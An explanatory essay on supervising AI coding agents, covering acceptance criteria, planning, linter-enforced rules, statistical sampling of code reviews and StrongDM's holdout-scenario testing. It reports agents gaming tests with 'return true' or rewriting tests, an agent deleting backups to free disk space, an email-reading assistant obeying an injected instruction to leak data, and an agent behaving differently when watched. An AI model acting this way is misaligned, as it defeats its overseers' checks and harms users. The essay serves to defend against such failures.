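Acceptance criteria are a checkable statement of what a correct result looks like. They came up repeatedly at a three-day retreat that the consultancy Thoughtworks and the software author Martin Fowler held in Engelberg, Switzerland, in June 2026. *Software Design in the Agentic Age* (Verraes, 2026) puts the attendance at about 60 industry leaders. According to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026), one participant said, "The only thing I don't want to outsource is the acceptance criteria." That makes sense because a lead judges everything else against the criteria, and an agent that wrote its own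 would be checking itself, as Leeson did at Barings.

Requirements are easier to settle when replacing an old system, because its behavior shows what users depend on. Engineers can record what it does with real data and test that the new system does the same. Where those tests conflicted with the written specification, participants at the retreat trusted the tests. Some kept known bugs, with the client's approval, in case another system relied on them. A new product has no such record, so somebody has to imagine the requirements.

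Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, worries most about requirements that nobody imagines. His example is an application that reads your email and makes a to-do list for the day. Its purpose is easy to describe, but few people would think to add that it must not delete messages it considers unimportant, or obey an incoming email that tells it to send private information to a stranger. Fowler is somewhat reassured by reports that recent models are excellent at finding security holes, so an agent may supply some of the missing requirements itself. But he finds it hard to imagine all the tests that would establish what a program should never do. Some teams write extra tests and hide them from the agent, but those tests can't cover a danger that nobody has thought of.

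Sometimes a lead can't state the criteria at all. In an old management joke, a boss says "bring me a rock" and rejects each one without explanation until one looks right. That is a miserable way to treat employees, but Sam Ruby, a software developer who led a session on the joke at the retreat, thinks it has become a reasonable way to work with agents, which return another attempt in minutes and don't get tired. That seems right for page layout, where the lead can recognise a good result on sight. It would be a bad way to specify refunds, because a wrong refund looks much like a right one.

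In *What Survived Contact* (2026), Ruby also defends non-engineer managers who direct agents themselves. He borrows from the management writer Peter Drucker, who advised managers to set objectives and leave the method to workers who know the specifics better. On this view, such managers need to learn to set objectives rather than to program. Fowler's worry applies especially to them, though, because people who have never run a live system don't know which disasters to rule out. Schluntz wouldn't advise people with no technical background to build a whole business this way, since they can't ask the right questions. The healthcare operator in Ferris and Bonilla's study had a similar difficulty with her backups.

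### Approving a plan

Besides the criteria for finished work, a lead settles a plan for reaching it. Before Claude writes a feature, Schluntz often spends 15 or 20 minutes with it in a separate conversation. Claude explores the codebase, and together they work out which files need to change and which existing patterns the new code should follow. He sometimes has Claude write the result into a document and then clears the rest of the conversation, which reduces about 100,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) to a few thousand. He specifies the method only where he cares about it, and aims to give Claude roughly what a new junior engineer would need. For the 22,000-line change, people spent days working on the requirements and design.

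Schluntz is one enthusiast at a company that sells agents. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) studied a wider group for *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*. Between August and October 2025, they watched 13 developers, each with at least three years of professional experience, work with agents for 45 minutes on tasks of their own choosing, and they surveyed 99 others. The 11 observed developers who created new features all controlled the design. Eight wrote the plan themselves, two revised the agent's draft, and one asked the agent to polish a plan written by a person. The other two were only fixing bugs.

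They also gave the agents work in small portions. Two developers had plans of 70 and 71 steps, but neither let the agent carry out more than six at once. Across the 13 developers, the median was 1.8 steps per request. One developer wrote a detailed plan for a feature that let users score annotations, and ended it by telling the agent to do only the first step.

The table shows how many survey respondents mentioned each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for agents.

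| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Vague or open-ended tasks | 0 | 7 |

The same task can reach an agent as a well-defined plan or a vague request, so the contrast between the two concerns the lead's work as much as the agent's ability. But Huang and colleagues collected opinions and did not measure whether planned work turned out better. They recruited respondents from GitHub projects connected with AI, and only 6% of the people they contacted replied. The models are also more than a year old, so some tasks in the lower half of the table would probably score better today. Few engineers who now get whole features from one request would hand over the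 work two steps at a time.

One pattern in the observations may last longer. Nine developers worked within their expertise and carefully reviewed every change. Three worked outside theirs, let the agent lead the implementation, and did not necessarily read the code, although they watched the agent's decisions and tested the results. These three gave the agent the most freedom on the work they knew least about, which is the opposite of Grove's advice to delegate familiar work. Their choice is understandable, because people most want help with unfamiliar work. Even so, one of the three checked beforehand that each part of the agent's plan would be testable, which takes general engineering skill but no knowledge of the subject.

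Planning can also become the slowest part of the job. According to Thoughtworks, some teams at the retreat tracked time spent producing code separately from time spent waiting for decisions. Agents had made coding much faster, but features took as long as before to reach users because decisions were no faster. Verraes expects people to keep doing high-level design, assisted by AI, and advises teams to build systems that human engineers could take over again if they had to.

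### Rules that a program enforces

An agent can follow a good plan in one session and undo part of it in a later session that doesn't include the plan, so some decisions have to hold for every task. A team at OpenAI tested how far a team could take this by forbidding itself to write any code. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the team's agents, running on OpenAI's Codex, made the first commit to an empty codebase in late August 2025. Within five months the codebase had grown to about a million lines through roughly 1,500 pull requests. The team began with three engineers and later grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers used the product.

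People could review pull requests but didn't have to, and agents did almost all of the reviewing. Reading a million lines once, at 400 an hour, would take 2,500 hours, or nearly five months of full-time work for three people. The team estimates that it built the product in about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand. Reading everything would therefore have roughly doubled the engineers' work, but the team would still have saved most of that time.

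Progress was slow at first. When an agent failed, the engineers usually asked what it was missing, such as a tool, a document or a check, and had Codex add it to the codebase, rather than just asking the agent to try harder. For example, they let agents start the product and operate it in a browser, so that an agent could reproduce a bug and record videos of the failure and then the fix.

The team made a similar correction to its instructions. It began with one long AGENTS.md, a file that agents receive with every task. The file took up space that the task needed, and agents couldn't tell which of its many important rules mattered most. Old rules piled up, and no automatic check could confirm that so much loose text was still accurate. The engineers cut the file to about 100 lines and made it a table of contents for a folder of design decisions, plans and quality grades. Automatic checks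 now test whether those documents are up to date and correctly linked, and a recurring agent looks for pages that no longer match the code. Agents can't see a decision that exists only in a chat thread, so the team writes it into the folder.

Others have also found that shorter instructions work better. Fowler notes that one participant at the June retreat kept the same kind of file below 200 lines. The Claude Code team cut its system prompt by 80% for the newest models, removing examples and many prohibitions. Cat Wu explained to Willison that a rule that is right 90% of the time still goes to the model every time. For example, "Always verify" is poor advice when someone has asked for a quick change to the wording on a button. This suggests that leads should use written instructions for context and judgement, and use a program to enforce any rule that must always hold.

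OpenAI's team did this with the structure of its code. It divided each area of the business into six layers, from basic data definitions to the screens that people see, and allowed code to depend on other layers in only one direction. Services that every area needs, such as logging in, come through a single interface. Linters, which are programs that scan code for forbidden patterns without running it, reject code that breaks these rules. In the online shop, a rule like this could stop the delivery form from writing directly to the database and bypassing the check that the parcel is still in the warehouse. The lead could then rule out that mistake without reading any of the form's 1,900 lines.

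The agents have a lot of freedom within these boundaries. For example, they must check the format of any data that enters the system, but may choose how. Lopopolo says that companies usually postpone such a strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that a team with agents needs it early.

The team also wrote its own error messages. An ordinary linter might report that a function is too long and leave the programmer to decide what to do. OpenAI's messages include instructions for repairing the fault. In an experiment described at the retreat, agents given ordinary linter output resolved fewer than half of the "code smells" (signs of poor structure). When the experimenters turned each warning into specific, step-by-step instructions, agents resolved about 90%. Thoughtworks does not report how many faults the experiment included or which model it used, so the exact figures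 may not carry over to another team. But a team could try the method on its own code in an afternoon.

The code still deteriorated, because agents copy the patterns they find, including the bad ones. For a while the whole OpenAI team spent every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop", but it couldn't keep up. So the engineers wrote their preferences down as "golden principles". For example, agents must use shared code instead of writing another private version of the same helper, and they must not guess the format of data. Background agents now search regularly for violations and open small pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo says that a person can review most of these in under a minute, after which they merge automatically. At 400 lines an hour, a reviewer can read about seven lines in a minute, so anyone who approves a larger cleanup that quickly is relying on the rules and tests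 more than on reading the code.

Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at Thoughtworks, found the project interesting, but she points out in *Harness Engineering* (Böckeler, 2026) that the measures all protect the internal quality of the code, and that the account doesn't explain how the team verified that the product did what it should. The criticism is slightly harsh, given the browser tests and the videos, but Lopopolo reports no figure for escaped defects. Böckeler also notes that OpenAI has an interest in persuading people that AI can maintain code, and she doubts that every older codebase is worth fitting with such rules. A team that runs a strict linter for the first time on ten years of inconsistent code may get more warnings than it can handle.

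Lopopolo acknowledges that the team doesn't know whether the structure of a codebase written entirely by agents will stay coherent over years, or how the arrangement will change as models improve. The team is still learning where human judgement helps most and how to turn that judgement into lasting rules. He also warns other teams not to expect the same results without a similar investment.

His account is less convincing on when to let code through. Few checks can block a merge in his team's codebase, because "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He justifies this by the volume of work, and says it would be irresponsible for a team that produced less. But producing more code doesn't make faults less harmful. They did little harm here because most of the users were colleagues trying an early version, who could put up with a fault until the next fix. If the same team had been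 writing payroll software, a mistake could have reached thousands of people's bank accounts before anyone corrected it.

### How much to hand over

Participants at the Engelberg retreat disagreed about how much freedom agents should have, and some of the sharpest disagreement was about live systems. Operations engineers, who keep software running, described agents that respond to an alert, work through diagnostic steps and summarize the likely cause for a person, then stop without attempting a repair. A wrong repair to a live system does damage at once and may be hard to undo, and the engineers had no easy way to tell beforehand whether a proposed repair was right. Some participants did not even want agents to suggest one, because a tired person at three in the morning is likely to accept the first plausible idea.

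Another participant's team had gone almost to the opposite extreme. A person approves a plan, an agent designs and builds the change and takes it most of the way to release, and a person reviews the result. Nobody checks the steps in between. The team makes a tool for engineers with clear inputs, outputs and correct answers, so the team can easily test whether the agent has succeeded. The participant said the same confidence would be much harder to justify for regulated payroll software.

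Kief Morris, another participant, attributes the contrast to the teams' circumstances in a summary of the retreat that Fowler found convincing. One team could easily discover and reverse a mistake and the other couldn't, so they could differ this way even if they were equally bold and had the same opinion of the models. Thoughtworks therefore advises companies to decide how much freedom to give agents separately for each system, according to the risk, how reversible the agent's actions are, and the blast radius, meaning how much one wrong action can damage. The same lead might let an agent build the shop's gift-wrap page from a single request, insist on approving a detailed plan before it changes the delivery form, and allow it only to diagnose faults in the payment system.

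These settings can also change as a team learns. The best teams at the retreat added rules as they worked. They let agents fail where failure would do little harm, had the agents propose improvements to the harness after each session, and used people mainly to prune the results. A rule written after a real failure is more likely to be useful than an imagined one, but a team can't learn this way from failures that are too serious to allow even once.

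People let software make some decisions without worrying, even on a live system. A database service discussed at the retreat had enlarged its own disk for years without incident. Its makers had built a reliable mechanism for that one action and let it decide nothing else. Another participant described an agent that also ran short of disk space but had more remedies to choose from, and it deleted the backups to make room.

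## How many changes should a lead check, and what does a clean sample prove?

Once an agent returns finished work, the lead has to decide whether anyone should read it. Osmani doesn't say how large a sample people should read. Factory statisticians studied this problem long before coding agents existed, and much of their arithmetic also applies to pull requests.

### When a change is worth reading

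The decision depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance that a change is defective, and d the chance that a reviewer finds a defect if there is one. Let k₁ be the cost of a review and k₂ the cost of a defect that escapes.

The team pays k₁ for every review. It saves k₂ only if the change is defective and the reviewer notices, and the chance of both is d × p. On average, then, a review pays for itself when

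d × p × k₂ > k₁

Suppose a review costs $60, or about 42 minutes of an engineer's time at $85 an hour. Suppose also that 2% of changes are defective and reviewers find 60% of the defects.

| | Internal reporting tool | Payment code |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an escaped defect | $500 | $50,000 |
| Average saving from a review | 0.6 × 0.02 × $500 = $6 | 0.6 × 0.02 × $50,000 = $600 |
| Cost of the review | $60 | $60 |
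| Decision | Don't review | Review |
| Value of p at which the decision changes | 20% | 0.2% |

A rough guess at p is good enough for both decisions, because it would have to be wrong by a factor of ten to change either one. The guess matters more when the cost of an escaped defect falls between those two cases, at around $5,000.

A lead with ten hours a week for reading may not have time for every change that passes this test, and should then rank the changes by savings per hour of review. A 42-minute review that saves $600 on average comes before a three-hour review that saves $1,200, because the first saves more than $850 an hour and the second saves $400.

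The inequality is a version of the "all-or-none rule" that the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). His example was a factory that buys parts from a supplier. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* explains that Deming assumed the factory tests every finished product before it leaves, and that a defective part always makes the product fail. An uninspected bad part therefore costs the factory some rework but never reaches a customer. If p is greater than k₁/k₂, the factory should inspect every part, and otherwise it should inspect none. Inspecting only some is never the cheapest choice, because if all the parts carry the same risk, an inspection worth doing on one is worth doing on all. Acceptance sampling means judging a whole batch by a few items. According to Baudin (2017), Deming called it a waste of money that guaranteed defective products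 for some customers.

Two of his assumptions fail for software. Reviewers miss things, which is why d appears in the inequality, and no final test reliably stops a bad change, so k₂ has to include the harm to users. But his conclusion still holds for a group of changes with the same p and k₂. A lead who reads a third of the changes to the reporting tool in order to catch defects loses an average of $54 on each one.

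Leads still have good reasons to sample. They don't know p and have to read some changes to estimate it. The changes also differ in risk far more than a supplier's bolts do.

### How many defects a reader finds

The 60% in the example is slightly optimistic. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, planted 48 problems in 12 small programs of 75 to 528 lines and had 29 developers with professional experience review them. Developers who worked without AI help found a median of 50% of the planted problems and took 42 minutes on average. The median was also 50% for those who started from a ChatGPT review. Across these two groups, developers found every planted problem in only 12 of 48 reviews.

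Most of the problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain. Only 22% of the problems in the Java programs and 36% in the Python programs affected what the program did. The 50% figure is therefore a rough guide to the most harmful defects.

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) tested whether code reviewers notice security flaws. They asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. Every version of the change contained an ordinary bug that appeared only in an unusual case, and one of two security flaws. One flaw was an SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip database commands into an input field. The other was a missing limit on a number, which let users gain by entering a negative value. After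 the first review, the researchers told participants that the change contained a vulnerability and let them look again.

| Defect | Found at first | Found by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bug | 76 of 146 (52%) | 76 of 146 (52%) |
| SQL injection | 52 of 80 (65%) | 65 of 80 (81%) |
| Missing limit on a number | 14 of 66 (21%) | 21 of 66 (32%) |

Both security flaws arise because the program trusts what a user types. But participants were three times as likely to find SQL injection, a standard textbook topic, as the other flaw, which has no famous example. So the same reviewer's d varies with the kind of defect and with what the reviewer is looking for. Several participants said they had been checking whether the code was correct and hadn't thought about security until the warning. A lead may get more from the same $60 by asking a reviewer how a stranger could misuse a form than by asking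 for a general opinion, though a warning on every change would probably lose its effect.

If reviewers missed defects independently of each other, a second reader of the payment code would save an average of $240 and a third $96, so each would be worth paying $60 for. Tufano and colleagues found some support for independence, since developers who reviewed the same program unaided tended to comment on different lines. But most people overlooked the missing limit even after a warning, which is evidence against independence. Adding readers achieves little if they all overlook the same flaw.

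Older studies give similar figures. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) reports that reviewers found about 43% of defects when they read in their own way and 35% with a checklist, and cites an average of 57% for software inspections. According to *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Michael Fagan's inspections at IBM in 1976 found 38 defects per thousand lines, against 8 for unit tests, which check small pieces of a program separately. But Fagan's inspections went through six stages, from planning to follow-up, and were much more thorough than a colleague's quick review of a pull request.

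*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review should no longer count as assurance for agents' code. It cites a study by Bacchelli and Bird, in which most review comments concerned style, small improvements and questions about intent. It also cites Czerwonka and colleagues, who concluded that reviews at Microsoft "do not find bugs", meaning deep logic errors. These findings are a good reason to doubt that everyday review performs as well as review in an experiment. But counting comments doesn't give a value for d, because a reviewer can write nine comments about names and a tenth that stops a wrong refund. According to Infrastructure as Code, one session at the Thoughtworks retreat ended with the remark that nobody could cite hard data on how many real defects manual review had ever caught. The nearest substitute for that data is the share of planted defects that reviewers catch.

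Agents probably make d lower, because they produce sprawling changes and long review queues. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compares 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that caught a security defect with 374 that let one through. Reviewers were more likely to miss the defect if the change was spread over many directories or if they had done many reviews. Because the study selected its cases by outcome, it can't be used to estimate what share of defects reviewers catch overall.

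Reviewers may also overestimate how well they understand an agent's work. Spinellis points out in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* that programmers who change unfamiliar code themselves soon get stuck if they don't understand it. Someone who approves an agent's change after it has passed its tests doesn't get stuck in this way, so they can misunderstand the change without ever finding out.

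No study here measures how many defects people find in current coding agents' work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that formal research on developers' oversight is still lacking. A lead might reasonably start with a d of 0.5 for ordinary bugs and 0.2 for unfamiliar security flaws. Even at 0.2, reading the payment code costs $60 and saves $200 on average.

Teams can also measure d by planting defects in their own changes, as long as they remove the defects before release. A few defects won't give a precise estimate. In an experiment in *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an AI auditor found 10 of 12 planted defects at first, and all 12 once the researchers counted two further attempts. The 95% confidence interval for that perfect score runs from 75.8% to 100%.

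### What a clean sample proves

Suppose a lead reads n changes chosen at random and would recognise any defect. Each change has a chance of 1 − p of being sound, so the chance that the sample contains at least one defective change is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of changes that are defective | Changes to read for a 95% chance of meeting one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
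| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A lead who has found no problems can use the same formula to calculate how high p might still be. The usual method is to solve (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time. For small p the answer is close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. After 100 clean changes, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore about 3%.

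A Place for Mom, an American company that helps families find care for older relatives, has used agents to build its Grace platform from the first commit. According to AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*, the team merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months. If a lead checked 5% of them, or 141, and found no defects, the upper bound on the defect rate would be 2.1%, so about 60 of the merged changes could still be defective.

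That calculation assumes reviewers catch every defect. If they find only half, a clean sample limits d × p, the detection rate times the defect rate, so the upper bound on p doubles. The team could then have about 120 defective changes after the same clean sample.

The formula also assumes that defects occur independently. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, tested AI code review and found no errors among 178 claims. The usual calculation gives an upper bound of about 2%, but Kwon declined to cite it as a limit on the real error rate, partly because the claims came from only eight cases, and claims about the same code are likely to be right or wrong together.

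Agents' changes cluster in a similar way. If ten changes come from the same misunderstood instruction, a lead who has read one learns little from reading a second. In the extreme case, 100 changes that fall into ten groups, each entirely sound or entirely defective, count as only ten observations. The upper bound on the defect rate after a clean sample is then 26% instead of 3%. A lead can reduce this problem by sampling across tasks, agents and days.

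Random sampling is unlikely to catch a rare disaster. If one change in 10,000 would be disastrous, a random 5% sample has a 5% chance of including it, so a reviewer who finds half of all defects would stop it 2.5% of the time. The Grace team would take about three years to merge 10,000 changes, so even a long clean record would provide almost no evidence about a fault that rare. Because sampling only measures common faults, a lead has to protect against rare ones by limiting the damage that a single change can do.

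### Reading more where mistakes cost more

In stratified sampling, the lead divides the changes into groups, or strata, and chooses a separate sampling rate for each. Suppose the online shop's agents produce 1,000 changes in a quarter and the lead has time for 150 reviews. A simple random sample would include only about seven or eight of the 50 changes to payment code. The lead could instead read all 50 and divide the other 100 reviews among the remaining groups.

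| Part of the shop | Changes | Read | Defective among those read | Estimated defective in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | 50 | 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Customer pages | 250 | 60 | 6 | 25 |
| Internal tools | 700 | 40 | 1 | 17.5 |
| Total | 1,000 | 150 | 17 | 52.5 |

Scaling each group's results up to its full size gives an estimated defect rate of just over 5% for the agents' changes. The rate in the sample was higher, at 17 of 150, or 11%, because the lead deliberately read most where defects were most common. The figure for internal tools is very uncertain, since one defect in 40 changes is compatible with a true rate of well under 1% or more than 10%. The lead can tolerate that uncertainty because defects in those tools do little harm.

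The strata should group changes, as far as possible, by how likely a defect is and how much damage it would do. Osmani argues that AI code has known, locatable weaknesses, so a team can aim its reviews at them. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) applies this idea to AI reviewers, testing which kinds of change and codebase make them miss bugs to show where people should step in.

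Reading a change that is hard to review, such as one that touches thirty directories, is less valuable because d is low and the reader will probably miss the defect. Before reading such a change, the lead should have the agent split it into parts that a person can follow. The Chromium OS study similarly recommends avoiding tangled changes where possible.

The group where mistakes would do the least harm still needs a few reviews because the lead may have put changes there by mistake, as could have happened with the tidied code in the delivery example.

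### Letting the results set the rate

Grove's variable inspection had managers check less after a run of good work and more after a fault, but he gave no formula for it. Harold Dodge of Bell Labs had published one in 1943, for factories whose products came off the line one after another. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, sets out the plan in two steps:

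1. Inspect every item until i in a row are sound.
2. Then inspect only a fraction f, chosen without bias. At the first defective item, go back to step 1.

A lead could set i = 50 and f = 10%. If 2% of changes are defective and reviewers miss nothing, full inspection lasts for an average of 87 changes, because a defect often interrupts the run before it reaches 50. Sampling then lasts for an average of 1/(f × p), or 500 changes, of which the lead reads 50. Over a whole cycle, the lead reads 137 of 587 changes, or 23%. The general formula for the share inspected is

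F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ)

At p = 10%, F rises to 96%, because a run of 50 sound changes is so unlikely that the lead almost never leaves step 1. For a team merging 280 changes a month, at 42 minutes a review, that means nearly 190 hours of reading, compared with about 46 at the earlier figure. No single lead has that much time, so a plan stuck in step 1 is in practice a signal to stop delegating that kind of work until someone has improved the harness.

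With these settings and perfect reviewers, Dodge's plan keeps the average share of released changes that are defective to about 2.2% or less, whatever the value of p, as long as it stays constant. This works because a poor agent triggers so much inspection that few of its defects get through.

That protection depends heavily on how many defects the reviewers find. The next table compares reviewers who find every defect with reviewers who find half, assuming the team fixes every defect found. The calculation uses d × p in place of p to find how often the plan returns to full inspection.

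| Defective before review | Read by perfect reviewers | Defective after release | Read when d = 0.5 | Defective after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 23% | 1.5% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 59% | 2.0% | 28% | 4.3% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% | 59% | 7.0% |

When 10% of changes are defective, reviewers who catch only half the defects they see let through a 7% defect rate instead of 0.4%. The defects they miss reach users, and they also create seemingly clean runs that let the team review fewer changes. With d near 0.5, as the experiments suggest, the plan is much better at detecting a drop in quality than at keeping defects away from users.

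The team also has to agree on what counts as a defect. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) explains that an inspector must classify every item as defective or not. If a badly chosen name counts as a defect, the lead will rarely get past step 1.

Dodge's plan can be irritating to run because one defect brings back full inspection. Dodge and a colleague later proposed gentler versions. In one, the inspector checks the next four items after finding a defect, and returns to full inspection if any of those is bad or if another defect turns up soon afterwards. In another variation, the inspector goes back and checks the whole segment the defective item came from. This variation suits software well because agents' mistakes cluster and the merged code is still there to read.

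### When the model changes

The 2.2% limit depends on p being constant and each item being defective or sound independently of the others. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, calls this statistical control. Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit without statistical control. That limit is 15% for i = 50 and f = 10%.

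Hryniewicz's all-knowing "evil demon", which tries to outsmart the inspector, illustrates the reason. The demon supplies 50 perfect changes while the lead is reading everything, then only defective ones once sampling starts. On average, nine defective changes escape before the lead catches the tenth, which is 9 out of 60 changes, or 15%. An agent could come close to this only if it behaved differently when it expected people to read its work. A lead can make that harder by choosing changes to read at random after the agent has submitted them, rather than reading exactly every tenth one.

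Hryniewicz considers it much more realistic to assume that a process runs at an acceptable rate and then suddenly jumps to a bad one. That describes a model replacement quite well, since fault rates can differ widely between agents. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found signs of passwords or keys written directly into the code in 3.3% of the Claude Code pull requests it analysed, compared with 0.5% for both Codex and Cursor and 2.2% for people. The pull requests came from everyday use on different projects, so the projects may explain some of the gap. A team that switched agents could still see p for this fault rise or fall severalfold.

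If a lead is sampling 10% of changes when a new model arrives and the defect rate p jumps to 10%, the lead will find the first defective change after an average of 100 changes, by which time nine others have escaped. If reviewers find half of the defects in the changes they check, it takes an average of 200 changes, and 19 defects escape. A team that merges 280 changes a month would take about three weeks to merge those 200. If p jumps only to 5%, the delay doubles but the number of escapes stays the same.

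A lead who knows about the replacement can avoid most of this delay by returning to step 1 on the same day. A trial on fifty old tasks also helps, but even if the new model gets them all right, the rule of three puts the upper bound on p at about 6%. A model that fails one time in ten would probably make at least one mistake in the trial, but one that fails one time in thirty could easily make none. The same caution applies after a large change to the instructions or when the agent starts on a new kind of task, since either can change p even if the model stays the same.

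### Is sampling only a coping mechanism?

Some engineers dismiss sampling as a coping mechanism. In their experience, overloaded reviewers read a few files carefully, skim others and trust the tests for the rest, then call this a policy. The criticism is fair when reviewers choose files by mood or by what is at the top of the page. They can't estimate p from what they read, because easy or familiar files may be over-represented, and they usually keep no record that anyone could use to try. The same criticism applies to the rise in unreviewed merges that Faros AI measured, if nobody decided which changes could safely go unread.

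Sampling is systematic when the lead sets the rates beforehand, picks changes at random within each group, records the results, and reads more when the results get worse. This doesn't take much longer than reading the same number of files at whim. It also lets the lead give a colleague who asks about the quality of the agents' work an honest estimate of the defect rate, even if that estimate is only "somewhere below 6%".

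The critics have a stronger case with an agent that prints a secret key in a log, because one missed leak can be enough to do the damage. Sampling is a poor defence against that, and the inequality shows why a lead should use a program instead. Suppose a leaked key costs $50,000 and an automatic scan finds 90% of exposed keys for one cent a change. The scan pays for itself if more than about one change in 4.5 million exposes a key, so the team should run it on every change.

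## Can a lead judge the result without reading the code?

An automatic scan can check every change for leaked keys because keys look much the same wherever they appear. Code that causes a wrong refund has no such pattern, so a lead who wants to find the error without reading the code has to run the software and see what it does. This kind of test is called an outcome check.

Outcome checks can replace a lot of code reading if the result is visible and the lead has an independent way of knowing what it should be. They reveal little about technical debt, which doesn't show while the program runs. Most outcome checks are themselves software, often written by agents, so they can have faults too.

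### Four kinds of check

| Check | What the lead does | What a good result establishes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Runs chosen cases with known answers | Those cases work | Cases that nobody chose |
| Comparison with an old system | Runs both versions on the same inputs | The new version matches the old one on those inputs | Faults that both versions share |
| User scenarios | Has a person or an agent pursue a user's goal from start to finish | A user can reach that goal | Harm that the user wouldn't see |
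| Measurements in production | Watches errors, speed and complaints after release | Real use is going well by those measures | Anything that nobody measures |

Suppose an agent rewrites the code that calculates an online shop's delivery charges. A test might confirm that a two-kilo parcel costs $6 to deliver. The lead could also run last month's 10,000 orders through the old and new versions and compare the charges. If every charge matches, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03% on the share of similar orders that would differ. Nobody has to work out the right charge for any of those orders, so a comparison can cover far more cases than hand-written tests. But it won't reveal errors that both versions share, such as undercharging for deliveries to islands. If some charges differ, somebody has to decide which version is right.

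A scenario might have a customer pay with a voucher, change the delivery address to another country and pay the extra postage. Such a scenario can expose faults between parts of the shop that each pass their own tests. In production, customers also do things nobody imagined. If 500 of them use the new code without an error, the upper bound on the error rate is 0.6%, but only for errors that somebody would notice. A customer whose address appeared on a stranger's screen probably doesn't know and won't complain.

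### A software factory with no human reviewers

StrongDM sells software that controls who can get into a company's systems. In July 2025 its co-founder and chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started a three-person team that wrote no code by hand. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) gives the team's two rules, which are that people must not write code and must not review it. People supply specifications and scenarios, and agents write the code, run it and revise it until it does well enough. The team calls this a software factory.

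The team made little progress until it added tests, and then the agents began to take shortcuts. One was to write "return true". For example, an online shop might have a function that decides whether a customer may still change the delivery address. A test gives it an order that is still in the warehouse and expects the answer "true". An agent can pass that test with a function that ignores the order and always returns "true", which would let customers redirect parcels that had already left. That function would fail a second test with a dispatched order, but the agent could then write code that recognises only those two orders. It could also rewrite the test to match the code, because tests usually sit in the same codebase.

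What a pass is worth depends on how often broken code would also pass. Let p be the chance that a change is defective before the check, and m the chance that a defective change passes. If sound changes always pass, the chance that a change is defective after passing is

pm / (pm + 1 − p)

If the chance of a defect before testing (p) is 10% and the tests miss 10% of defects (m = 0.1), a pass lowers the chance of a defect to 1.1%. If the tests miss half of defects (m = 0.5), a pass lowers it only to 5.3%. An agent that fits its code to the tests pushes m towards 1, and at m = 1 a pass leaves the chance of a defect at 10%.

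McCarthy's team responded with holdout scenarios, which describe how the software should behave and are hidden from the agent that writes the code. The name comes from machine learning, where developers hold back some data from training to test whether a model works on examples it hasn't seen. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, compares the method to aggressive testing by an outside quality assurance team, which is effective but expensive when people do it.

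Hiding a scenario works less well each time the agent learns why its code failed. After ten rounds of feedback about a refund that is 40 cents short, the agent knows much of what the scenario contains and can write code that handles only that refund. A lead can keep some scenarios back for a final check and replace them once their results have influenced the code.

StrongDM also stopped treating success as a simple pass or fail. Some of its software has AI inside it, so the same request can turn out differently each time. The team runs its scenarios many times and uses an AI model to judge the results. It calls the overall score "satisfaction":

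satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user / all runs observed

Suppose a team runs 20 scenarios 50 times each, and the judge accepts 970 of the 1,000 runs. Satisfaction is 97%, but all 30 failures could belong to one scenario, which would then fail 60% of the time. If that scenario is a former employee trying to log in, the product isn't fit to sell. A lead should therefore look at the worst scenario as well as the average. Satisfaction will also be overstated if the judge accepts bad runs. If it accepts every good run and a third of the bad ones, a true satisfaction of 91% is measured as 94%. McCarthy gives no satisfaction figure for StrongDM's products and doesn't say how often people agree with the judge.

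### Testing against replicas

StrongDM's software works with other companies' services, and testing on the live versions is slow and sometimes risky. The team had agents build working replicas of six services: Okta (employee logins), Jira (task tracking), Slack (chat), and Google Docs, Drive and Sheets. McCarthy calls the collection a "Digital Twin Universe". The team can run thousands of scenarios an hour on it without hitting usage limits, paying fees or triggering the services' defences against abuse. The team can also stage failures that would be dangerous or impossible on the real services.

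Willison visited the team in October 2025 and saw the replicas working. As he understood it, the team gave agents a service's full public documentation and had them build a single program that imitated the service, with a simplified interface. Simulated employees then joined a simulated Slack and needed access to other simulated systems.

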